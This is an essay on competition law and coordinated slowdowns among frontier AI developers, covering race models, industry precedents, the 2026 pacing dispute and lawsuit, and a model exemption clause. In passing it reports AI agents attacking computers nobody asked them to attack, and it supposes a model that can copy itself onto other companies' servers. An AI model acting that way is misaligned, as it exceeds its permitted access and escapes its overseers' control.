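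When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose winning is worth 100, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 200. If it stays in with a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to lose 184.

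A firm can sometimes escape this by credibly promising to go slower. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, its competitors should then slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. Gan derives an exact condition for rivals to slow down in a different model. Each of *N* developers has a stake *B* that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe, and one of them also wins a prize *Π*. If one developer slows down a little, its rivals do the same only if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). This always holds for two developers. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times a developer's stake, and with five, more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

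Even a drastic promise by one developer reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for all. In Gan's model of three developers, when one cuts research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three make the same drastic cut, the chance falls to 6%, but development takes 69 months instead of 18. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule lowers the chance to 47%.

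### Who gets the cartel's profits

Cartel profits could pay for more careful development. In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that value, it makes AGI more dangerous. Nobody knows whether five licensees would be above or below it.

The effect on safety also depends on how the members divide the money. In Gan's starting case, the prize is three times one developer's stake. If a cartel tripled every member's stake and left the prize unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, because each member would have more to lose. If it instead tripled the prize and left the stakes unchanged, the chance would rise to 81%. An ordinary price agreement is closer to the second case, since the developer with the best model would win most of the customers at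 the higher price.

A price agreement might also make a slowdown harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike. In the simplest case it does so at a constant rate *λ*. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Two firms that start level with safety research can stay level with it permanently only if

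*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If a price agreement reduced the damage each firm's progress does to the other, so that *β* fell to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 0.75. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the firms could pace themselves before the agreement but not after, because advancing together would now benefit them more. Reducing enmity has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where nobody gains from a faster race in itself.

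Economists also disagree about whether greater danger deters racing. Fudenberg and Koh's model finds that it does, because a firm can avoid the risk by slowing down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), danger doesn't deter racing because the same risk appears in every firm's payoff and cancels out of each firm's decision about when to deploy.

### From a race to a question of trust

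*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes a race to cut safety from a price war. Companies would be better off cooperating in both cases, but a price war benefits customers. The paper also points out that companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete in research.

Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful. The company earns *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. It should be careful if

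*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose *a* is 8, *b* is 0, *c* is 6 and *d* is 4. The company will be careful if *p* is above two thirds. If a fine for recklessness lowers *c* to 4, *p* only has to be above one half. If a larger prize for winning raises *c* to 10, the company will be reckless even if *p* is 1. But if members earn an extra 4 only while all of them are careful, *a* rises to 12, and *p* only has to be above two fifths. High profits can therefore support caution if members lose them for breaking the safety rules.

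Some developers may already be in a situation where trust would help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

### Banks with something to lose

Banking offers the best evidence that protected profits make companies careful. A bank with a valuable licence loses future profits if it fails, but one with little to lose may gamble, especially if government insurance means its depositors no longer care what it does. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether growing competition had made American banks riskier in this way. Keeley's 1988 working paper describes the sample as 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

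Keeley measured market power by the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors thought them safer. Looser state laws on branches and bank ownership had reduced the ratio by letting competitors in. But a bank's market value can also be high because it is well run, so the ratio doesn't measure only protection from competition.

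John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that this theory left out how borrowers respond to higher interest rates. Banks with market power charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest choose riskier projects, so more of them default. With Abu Al Jalal, they tested this in 2006 on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more profitable but more likely to fail.

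The evidence from banking is divided. The two sides used different measures and periods, and neither studied collusion directly. The reply has a plausible equivalent in AI, since a hospital that pays three times as much per token might check the model's answers less often or switch to a cheap open model without safeguards.

### Carmakers that agreed to do less

Carmakers provide clearer evidence, because their alleged agreements concerned the harmful feature itself. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install them only on the same dates. One alleged agreement was to keep exhaust controls off cars in California until the 1967 model year, although the companies could have fitted them a year earlier. In 1964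 California approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations.

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on cleaning diesel exhaust. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how much fluid a car would use. Each company thus assured the others that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million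 because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' common standards for the AdBlue filler neck and the quality of the fluid.

The carmakers saved money by agreeing to do less about exhaust fumes, because most people who breathe a carmaker's fumes are not its customers. Nuclear power companies had a different incentive, because a serious accident at one plant threatens the whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because the federal nuclear regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

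The safety argument for cooperation among licensees is much stronger for catastrophic risks than for AI safety in general. An AI catastrophe would hurt the licensees too, so they have some reason to agree on strict precautions against one. They have less reason to agree on protection against fraud or invasions of privacy, where the victims are often outsiders. Competition can help prevent ordinary accidents, because customers want reliable products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks, for example by rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

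### Airlines that lost their protection

Alfred Kahn wrote that accident rates for American airlines from 1979 to 1990 were 20% to 45% lower, depending on the measure, than in the six or twelve years before deregulation in 1978. If protected profits had kept the airlines safe, accidents should have become more common after deregulation. Better aircraft and air traffic control had been reducing accidents for decades, so the decline should not be credited to competition, but competition did no obvious harm to safety.

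Profits may still affect how safe an individual airline is. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. This differs from the earlier studies that GAO cited. Both findings can be right, because the FAA's safety rules stayed in force throughout, and direct safety regulation can outweigh financial pressure. AI regulators could therefore watch financially weak licensees more closely without protecting every licensee's profits. But they don't yet have tests as reliable as those for aircraft.

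### What weakens a slowdown

Developers outside the club could catch up while its members pause. Outsiders who are six months behind could do so during a six-month pause, though they would probably take longer because they learn partly from the members' releases. The members' lead is therefore a rough limit on how long they can pause without the outsiders' cooperation. RAND modelled the choice between countries and concluded that incentives would continue to favour acceleration.

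Members can also cheat in secret. Fudenberg and Koh show that a slowdown is harder to sustain when rivals see a new model only after its release. Suppose firms agree to slow to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed. A firm that secretly works at full speed on a model for six months can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. An independent evaluator inside each company could shorten the time before rivals find out.

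However, faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks. Evaluators should therefore report breaches to the members quickly but share details of each developer's progress only with the regulator.

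Some members may want a lax common standard, as the carmakers did. A licensee whose model fails a strict test will argue for an easier one, and rivals with the same problem will support it. The regulator should write the minimum standard itself and accept better safeguards from outside suppliers, as California did.

A slowdown also helps only if safety research makes progress during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of models that already exist. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues. The paper also notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, delay in Gan's model would only lengthen people's exposure to danger.

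### A test for a proposed agreement

A regulator can put these questions to licensees that want to cooperate for the sake of safety:

| Question | Reason to allow it | Reason to refuse or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the safety terms work without any terms on prices, customers or sales volumes? | Members can delete the commercial terms. | Members say they will be careful only if they can also fix prices. |
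| May a member be safer than the agreement requires? | It sets a minimum. | It sets a maximum, or a common date before which nobody may introduce a safeguard. |
| Who would suffer the harm? | A catastrophe would ruin the members too. | Mostly outsiders would suffer, and the members wrote the standard. |
| Does it reduce the reward for being first? | It binds all the leading developers, and breaking it is expensive. | It leaves the race as it was, or makes winning more profitable. |
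| Could outsiders or hidden work defeat it before it ends? | It is shorter than the members' lead, and evaluators can see unreleased models. | Close competitors have not joined, or members check one another only after release. |
| What will the members do with the time? | They have named the safety work and will publish its results. | They promise only to wait. |

Suppose five licensees propose to hold back their next models for six months, freeze their prices in the meantime, and use one common set of tests before release. The regulator should reject the price freeze, because the pause does not depend on it. It should let any licensee add harder tests, and require all five to offer customers the chips they are no longer using for research. If the closest competitor outside the group is three months behind, the regulator should approve a three-month pause and extend it only if that competitor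 joins.

The licensees may reply that they cannot afford to pause without the price freeze. That could be true of a company with heavy debts. In that case, the regulator could fund some of the company's safety work from a levy on all licensees, which would cost customers less than letting five companies fix their prices.

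## Permitting safety agreements without permitting price fixing

A joint pause is not legal merely because a regulator approves it on safety grounds. Developers who agree to stop training and releasing models are restricting output, so an American court could apply the per se rule. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

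Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply it because teams have to agree on some rules before they can play each other. That reasoning fits AI developers less well because they all sell models today without an agreement to slow down, though they might argue that nobody can offer a safe frontier model unless everyone does. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not the developers' customers, but no court has tested that idea.

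Most other safety cooperation is easier to defend than the pause. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thought that courts would probably uphold joint testing and the exchange of incident reports under the rule of reason, though fear of a lawsuit could still discourage labs from doing either.

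### Four ways to pause together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which each frontier model is tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. During the pause, none of them publishes related research. They investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

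| Version | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each decides for itself, under public pressure. | Low, because there is no agreement. |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause. | High. A court could apply the per se rule. |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure, its own or a rival's. | Lower than for a direct contract, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work. |
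| Pausing requirement | Nothing to one another. The law orders them to pause. | None for obeying the law. |

Using a mutual auditor protects developers from antitrust liability less than it appears to. American courts have long been willing to treat separate contracts with a common partner as a single conspiracy if each party knew that the others were signing too, and here no developer would sign without knowing that. An auditor that used objective tests and had no discretion would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason.

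A pause will hold only if members commit to it, tell one another about failed tests, let someone check that they have stopped, and face penalties if they cheat. Plaintiffs in a cartel case usually have to infer an agreement from suspicious prices and evidence that competitors met. Here they could read the contract itself, and the inspectors' reports would show that everyone had carried it out. A developer's lawyers could reduce the legal risk by removing the inspections and penalties, but the developers would then have to trust one another, and any that expected a large enough lead would cheat.

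In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead therefore thinks that keeping the promise might create an illegal agreement.

### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need (quoted by the blogger thezvi in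 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They also wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Some senators had already got a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress almost always passes that bill, but the exemption had not become law by mid-September.

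On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. The five signatories were state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. Their encouragement fell far short of what the state-action doctrine requires, so it gave the companies no legal protection. The attorneys general of those states could still have sued over any resulting agreement.

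*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which it committed to immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*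 (Huamani, 2026).

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed the proposal the same day. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The response in Washington was hostile. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. On September 15 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said it alarmed him when companies asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious",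 because he thought the regulation would protect those companies from new competitors. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration made the same charge. Trump had complained that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules seem unlikely to both bankrupt the leading developers and protect them from competition, though a badly written law might bankrupt some companies and protect the rest.

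### Subscribers sue

On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* described the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a paid subscription less valuable. They seek to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

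The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan reported, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret minutes. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company that slows down on its own or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

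The companies have good answers. A company can agree with a rival about the dangers of speed without promising to slow down, and in a 2007 case against telephone companies the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is harder for them to answer, but much depends on whether that work concerned the pace of development or only safety tests. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and there is no sign in METR's November measurements that anyone had slowed down.

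Even a weak case can deter a real agreement. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay for these services, and a jury finds that a six-month slowdown cost each of them $2 a month. The loss would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled on any part of the case by early December 2026.

### From a waiver to a speed limit

Eleven days after the suit, the companies signed the White House Accord, which gave them no immunity either. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei still thought stopping or pausing AI development altogether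 was neither feasible nor desirable. In the meantime, Anthropic would take some first steps voluntarily and alone, which carries little antitrust risk.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI returned to the idea of an agreement, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, as The Next Web reported that month. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's scores and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

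A single score would help a pause hold, because everyone could see who had broken it, but it would help a plaintiff just as much. If five developers promised not to pass a certain score until a date they had all approved, they would have agreed on a maximum quality for their products and a common release date for anything better. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic also followed the pattern that the *Buist* plaintiffs complain of, in which one company makes a public proposal and a competitor publicly replies. However, neither company had committed to a limit, and Kaplan's reply was partly a criticism.

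### Is an exemption needed?

Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption has some legal support, since most joint safety work is probably already lawful. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about a coordinated slowdown. One position it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles are enough to identify genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. An exemption might even do harm by suggesting that everything outside it is illegal.

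The other objection is that companies would abuse an exemption. The airlines' fare conferences kept theirs for six decades, largely because nobody had to justify it again by a fixed date. AI companies also want the exemption at a time when regulation may make it harder to compete with them, and Ferguson worries about this combination.

Supporters reply that uncertainty also does harm. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) backed a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Felstead also wants clearer protection but opposes a general exemption, because parts of the AI industry are already concentrated.

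The opponents are mostly right about tests and incident reports, for which official guidance would probably be enough. They are less convincing about a binding pause. Courts may be able to tell a sincere pause from a sham under existing law, but only after years of litigation, and under the per se rule they would not consider the difference. A joint pause by developers therefore needs either legal protection for the agreement or a law that makes the agreement unnecessary.

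### The American routes

New guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be among the quickest remedies. Their 2000 guidelines had "safety zones" for competitors with no more than 20% of a market between them, and for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. Neither zone would cover a pause by all the leading developers. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, as *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents wanted protection for AI safety work. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* suit.

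Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it will sue, that it declines to say, or that it does not presently intend to sue, which leaves it free to sue later. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. Still, a letter would suit a joint testing programme, and requesting one forces the companies to write down exactly what they plan to do.

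The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers more protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face only single damages instead of triple, so the $720 million in the earlier example would fall to $240 million. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. It excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict what members sell, along with most exchanges of information about prices, costs and sales. It probably would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if they are open, temporary and subject to review.

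Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has the advantage of already being law. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for national defence, and a company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The safeguards are unusually strict. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, officials run the meetings, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. But those companies were trying to increase supply. A president would have to explain why producing less AI helps national defence, and one who wants to outpace China is unlikely to try.

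Congress could instead write a new exemption. In 2015 it exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft borrows that approach for AI. The draft would protect the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose is to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The wording suits incident reports, but a promise to stop training is neither information nor assistance in the ordinary sense. The wording is also loose enough that developers could tell each other what their safety filters cost and say they were reducing a risk.

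Finally, Congress could order developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Developers would not need an agreement, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A law would bind even a developer that would refuse a voluntary pause, so the others would risk less by stopping. But the companies could lobby for thresholds that suit them, and antitrust law protects that lobbying.

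### The European route

European developers would rely on the exception in Article 101. Since 2004, companies have judged for themselves whether they meet its four conditions. They can start cooperating at once, but they face fines and claims for damages if they judge wrongly.

An encouraging precedent is a European Commission decision, published in 2000, that allowed nearly all the makers of washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. The agreement restricted output and removed some of the cheapest machines from the shops. The Commission accepted it because customers would save on electricity, the public would benefit from less pollution, and the makers would still compete on price, brand and performance.

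A pause limited to models that fail a particular danger test resembles that agreement, but a halt to all new models does not, because it would leave little competition over how fast models improve, which is one of the main ways AI developers compete. The developers would also have to show that the benefit is likely, which is easier for energy savings than for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Even if the European Commission took a favourable view, a jury in California could still find the developers liable.

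| Route | Speed | Protection | Supervision | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Months | Weak. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue. | Little after publication | Low, unless the wording is vague |
| Business review letter | Months for each plan | Weak. It states only the department's present intention. | One review in advance | Low, because the plan is specific |
| 1993 research Act | Available now for research; a pause needs an amendment | Moderate. Rule of reason and, after notification, single damages. | Little beyond the notification | Moderate if Congress adds pauses without a reviewer |
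| Defense Production Act | Months, if the president is willing | Strong for approved conduct | Close | Moderate. A president could favour some companies. |
| Statutory exemption | Probably a year or more | Strong | Whatever Congress requires | High if the terms are broad |
| Binding legal limit | Probably a year or more | Complete for obeying it | The regulator enforces it | Companies may shape the limit |
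| Article 101 exception | Immediate | Uncertain until an authority or court decides | Mostly afterwards | Moderate, because companies judge themselves |

A binding limit is the best choice for a licensing regime when the states can define the danger in advance. But they will not foresee every danger, and a regulator may need months to write a rule for a new one. A narrow exemption is useful until that rule is written.

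### A model clause

Each participating state could enact the following text, since one country's exemption does not bind another country's courts.

> This clause protects only agreements among licensees to test models for dangerous capabilities, to report safety incidents to one another, and to pause the training or release of models that share a dangerous capability found by a named test. Protection begins when the safety regulator and the competition authority have both approved the agreement in writing, and ends after six months unless both renew it on new evidence. In an emergency, licensees may pause for up to fourteen days without approval if they notify both authorities within 24 hours. On approving an agreement, the authorities must publish it with their reasons, withholding only details that would help someone cause serious harm. Officials from both authorities must attend every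 meeting, and either authority may order changes or withdraw approval. Licensees may not exchange information about prices, costs, customers, sales volumes or commercial plans. The agreement binds only its signatories, who may not penalise anyone who stays out or ask a supplier to do so, and no state may make signing a condition of a licence. Competition law applies in full to all other conduct.

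Suppose one of five licensees finds that its unreleased model can copy itself onto other companies' servers. It tells the regulator, which asks the other four to run the same test. Two of their models fail. The first licensee and the two whose models failed stop work on those models, while the other two carry on. All five keep selling their existing products at whatever prices they like. If the three that paused also agreed not to discount their subscriptions during the pause, customers could sue them for triple damages over that agreement.

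Felstead gives two examples of agreements that could be well meant but still illegal, and the clause would protect neither. In one, developers set a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research. In the other, they avoid duplicating effort by leaving business customers to one company and consumers to another. The levy on licensees proposed earlier could pay for the safety research instead.

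The ban on sharing commercial information can't be complete, because rivals can infer from a pause that a product will be late. The regulator can limit the damage by sending the notices itself and leaving out the name of the developer whose model failed, although with only five licensees, the others may guess it.

Requiring two authorities to agree will sometimes delay or prevent a useful pause. The emergency rule gives them two weeks, which is enough to judge a single failed test but probably not a complicated plan. If they still disagree then, the protection lapses, and the safety regulator would have to use whatever power it has to order a pause directly.

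Paragraph 7 has the biggest drawback. A developer that refuses to sign can keep training while the signatories wait, and they may then decide not to wait at all. The signatories still should not be allowed to cut such a developer off from chips or cloud computing, because they could use that power against any newcomer that charged less, and call the newcomer reckless. Only the regulator should be able to stop a developer that has not agreed to stop, and it should have to prove the danger first.

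## Detecting a cartel inside the club and breaking it up

Competition law applies to anything licensees do outside an approved safety agreement, but someone has to notice when they break it. Five companies can fix a price in a few conversations, and customers who have never paid a competitive price may not realise they are overpaying.

### Who would look

National competition authorities have the strongest powers. They can search offices, demand documents and, in some countries, prosecute executives. But they can mostly use those powers only within their own borders, and an authority may be reluctant to investigate a company that its government considers a national asset.

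Private plaintiffs can sue without anyone's permission. The subscribers in the *Buist* case sued within a week of Amodei's essay because they could rely on public statements. Customers of a secret cartel have no such statements to rely on, and usually sue only after an authority has exposed it.

The licensing body would have the best information, because it would collect reports on computing power and could inspect developers' offices. But its staff would be safety experts who need the licensees' cooperation, so it should look for signs of collusion and leave the investigation to competition authorities.

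American nuclear law divides the work this way. In 1957 the Justice Department recalled a fear that the first companies in the atomic industry would quickly dominate it and deter newcomers. Section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the nuclear regulator to tell the attorney general promptly about anything that appears to violate antitrust law. The attorney general also had up to 180 days to advise on most licence applications for commercial reactors, until Congress ended this review for applications filed from August 2005.

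### Why no world competition authority exists

Governments have tried twice to deal with international cartels through a trade organisation. The first attempt, the Havana Charter of 1948, would have created an organisation that could investigate restrictive business practices and propose countermeasures, according to *WTO and competition policy*, a summary by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The US Congress never approved the charter, and the organisation never opened.

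The WTO set up a working group on competition in 1996. CUTS Geneva's *Trade and Competition Policy* (2023) attributes the renewed interest to national authorities' inability to stop cartels run from abroad. Companies, however, complained that too many authorities had to approve the same merger. Fourteen had to clear the one between the razor makers Gillette and Wilkinson.

In 2001 the WTO's members agreed to negotiate on competition after their 2003 meeting in Cancún, but only if that meeting settled the terms by "explicit consensus". Any member could therefore block the talks, as the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale noted. The EU was the leading advocate of competition rules, but many developing countries did not want new obligations. The Cancún meeting failed, and on August 1, 2004 the members dropped the subject, according to the WTO's *Investment and competition*.

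Even if the negotiation had succeeded, each country would still have investigated for itself, because the agenda covered rules on hard-core cartels, voluntary cooperation and help for poorer countries' authorities, but not a world authority. Competition rules would be easier to agree in an AI licensing treaty, which would cover one industry and perhaps a few dozen states, and could make the rules a condition of taking part. The states could agree to share evidence and let one authority lead each case, which should not be the authority of any suspect's home country.

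### Signs in the data

Authorities can search prices and sales for patterns that suggest collusion, a method called screening. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) distinguishes structural screens from behavioural ones. Structural screens pick out markets where a cartel could easily form, such as those with few sellers and high barriers to entry. They would flag any closed club of AI licensees, whether or not its members were colluding. Behavioural screens look for signs that a cartel has already formed.

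One sign of a cartel is a price that stays steady while costs fall. Another is market shares that hardly move, which would be odd in AI because the leading model changes often. Long contracts can also keep shares stable, however. Licensees might also change their prices by the same amount at the same time. They may have agreed to do so, or they may be responding to a rise in chip prices or using software that copies competitors' prices.

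Another warning sign is that customers cannot switch to a supplier across a border. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari describe how organised crime rigged bids for large concrete contracts in New York in the 1980s, when concrete there cost 70% more than in other American cities. AI services are much easier to transport than concrete, so if Brazilian customers pay far more than American ones for the same model, something is stopping them from buying at the American price. It may be a privacy law or an export control. An investigator could ask a Brazilian company to request quotes from all five licensees. If four declined and recommended the fifth, the investigator would have good reason to suspect that the licensees had agreed to divide up the market.

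### The price of frozen perch

The best-known test of steady prices as a sign of collusion involves several companies that rigged bids to supply frozen seafood to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) compared the prices the centre paid for frozen perch during the conspiracy, from January 1987 to July 1988, with those it paid after the conspiracy collapsed, from September 1988 to September 1989. The paper used the price of fresh perch as a measure of cost.

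| Dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After its collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 3.544 | 2.97 | −16.2% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average price | 2.2% | 9.5% | +332% |
| Average cost | 0.722 | 0.771 | +6.8% |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.114 | 0.173 | +51.8% |

The standard deviation measures how far prices typically stray from their average. Dividing it by the average gives the coefficient of variation, which can be compared across cheap and expensive products. During the conspiracy, the price varied less than the cost, by 7.8 cents compared with 11.4 cents. Costs varied more afterwards, but not nearly enough to explain the change in prices.

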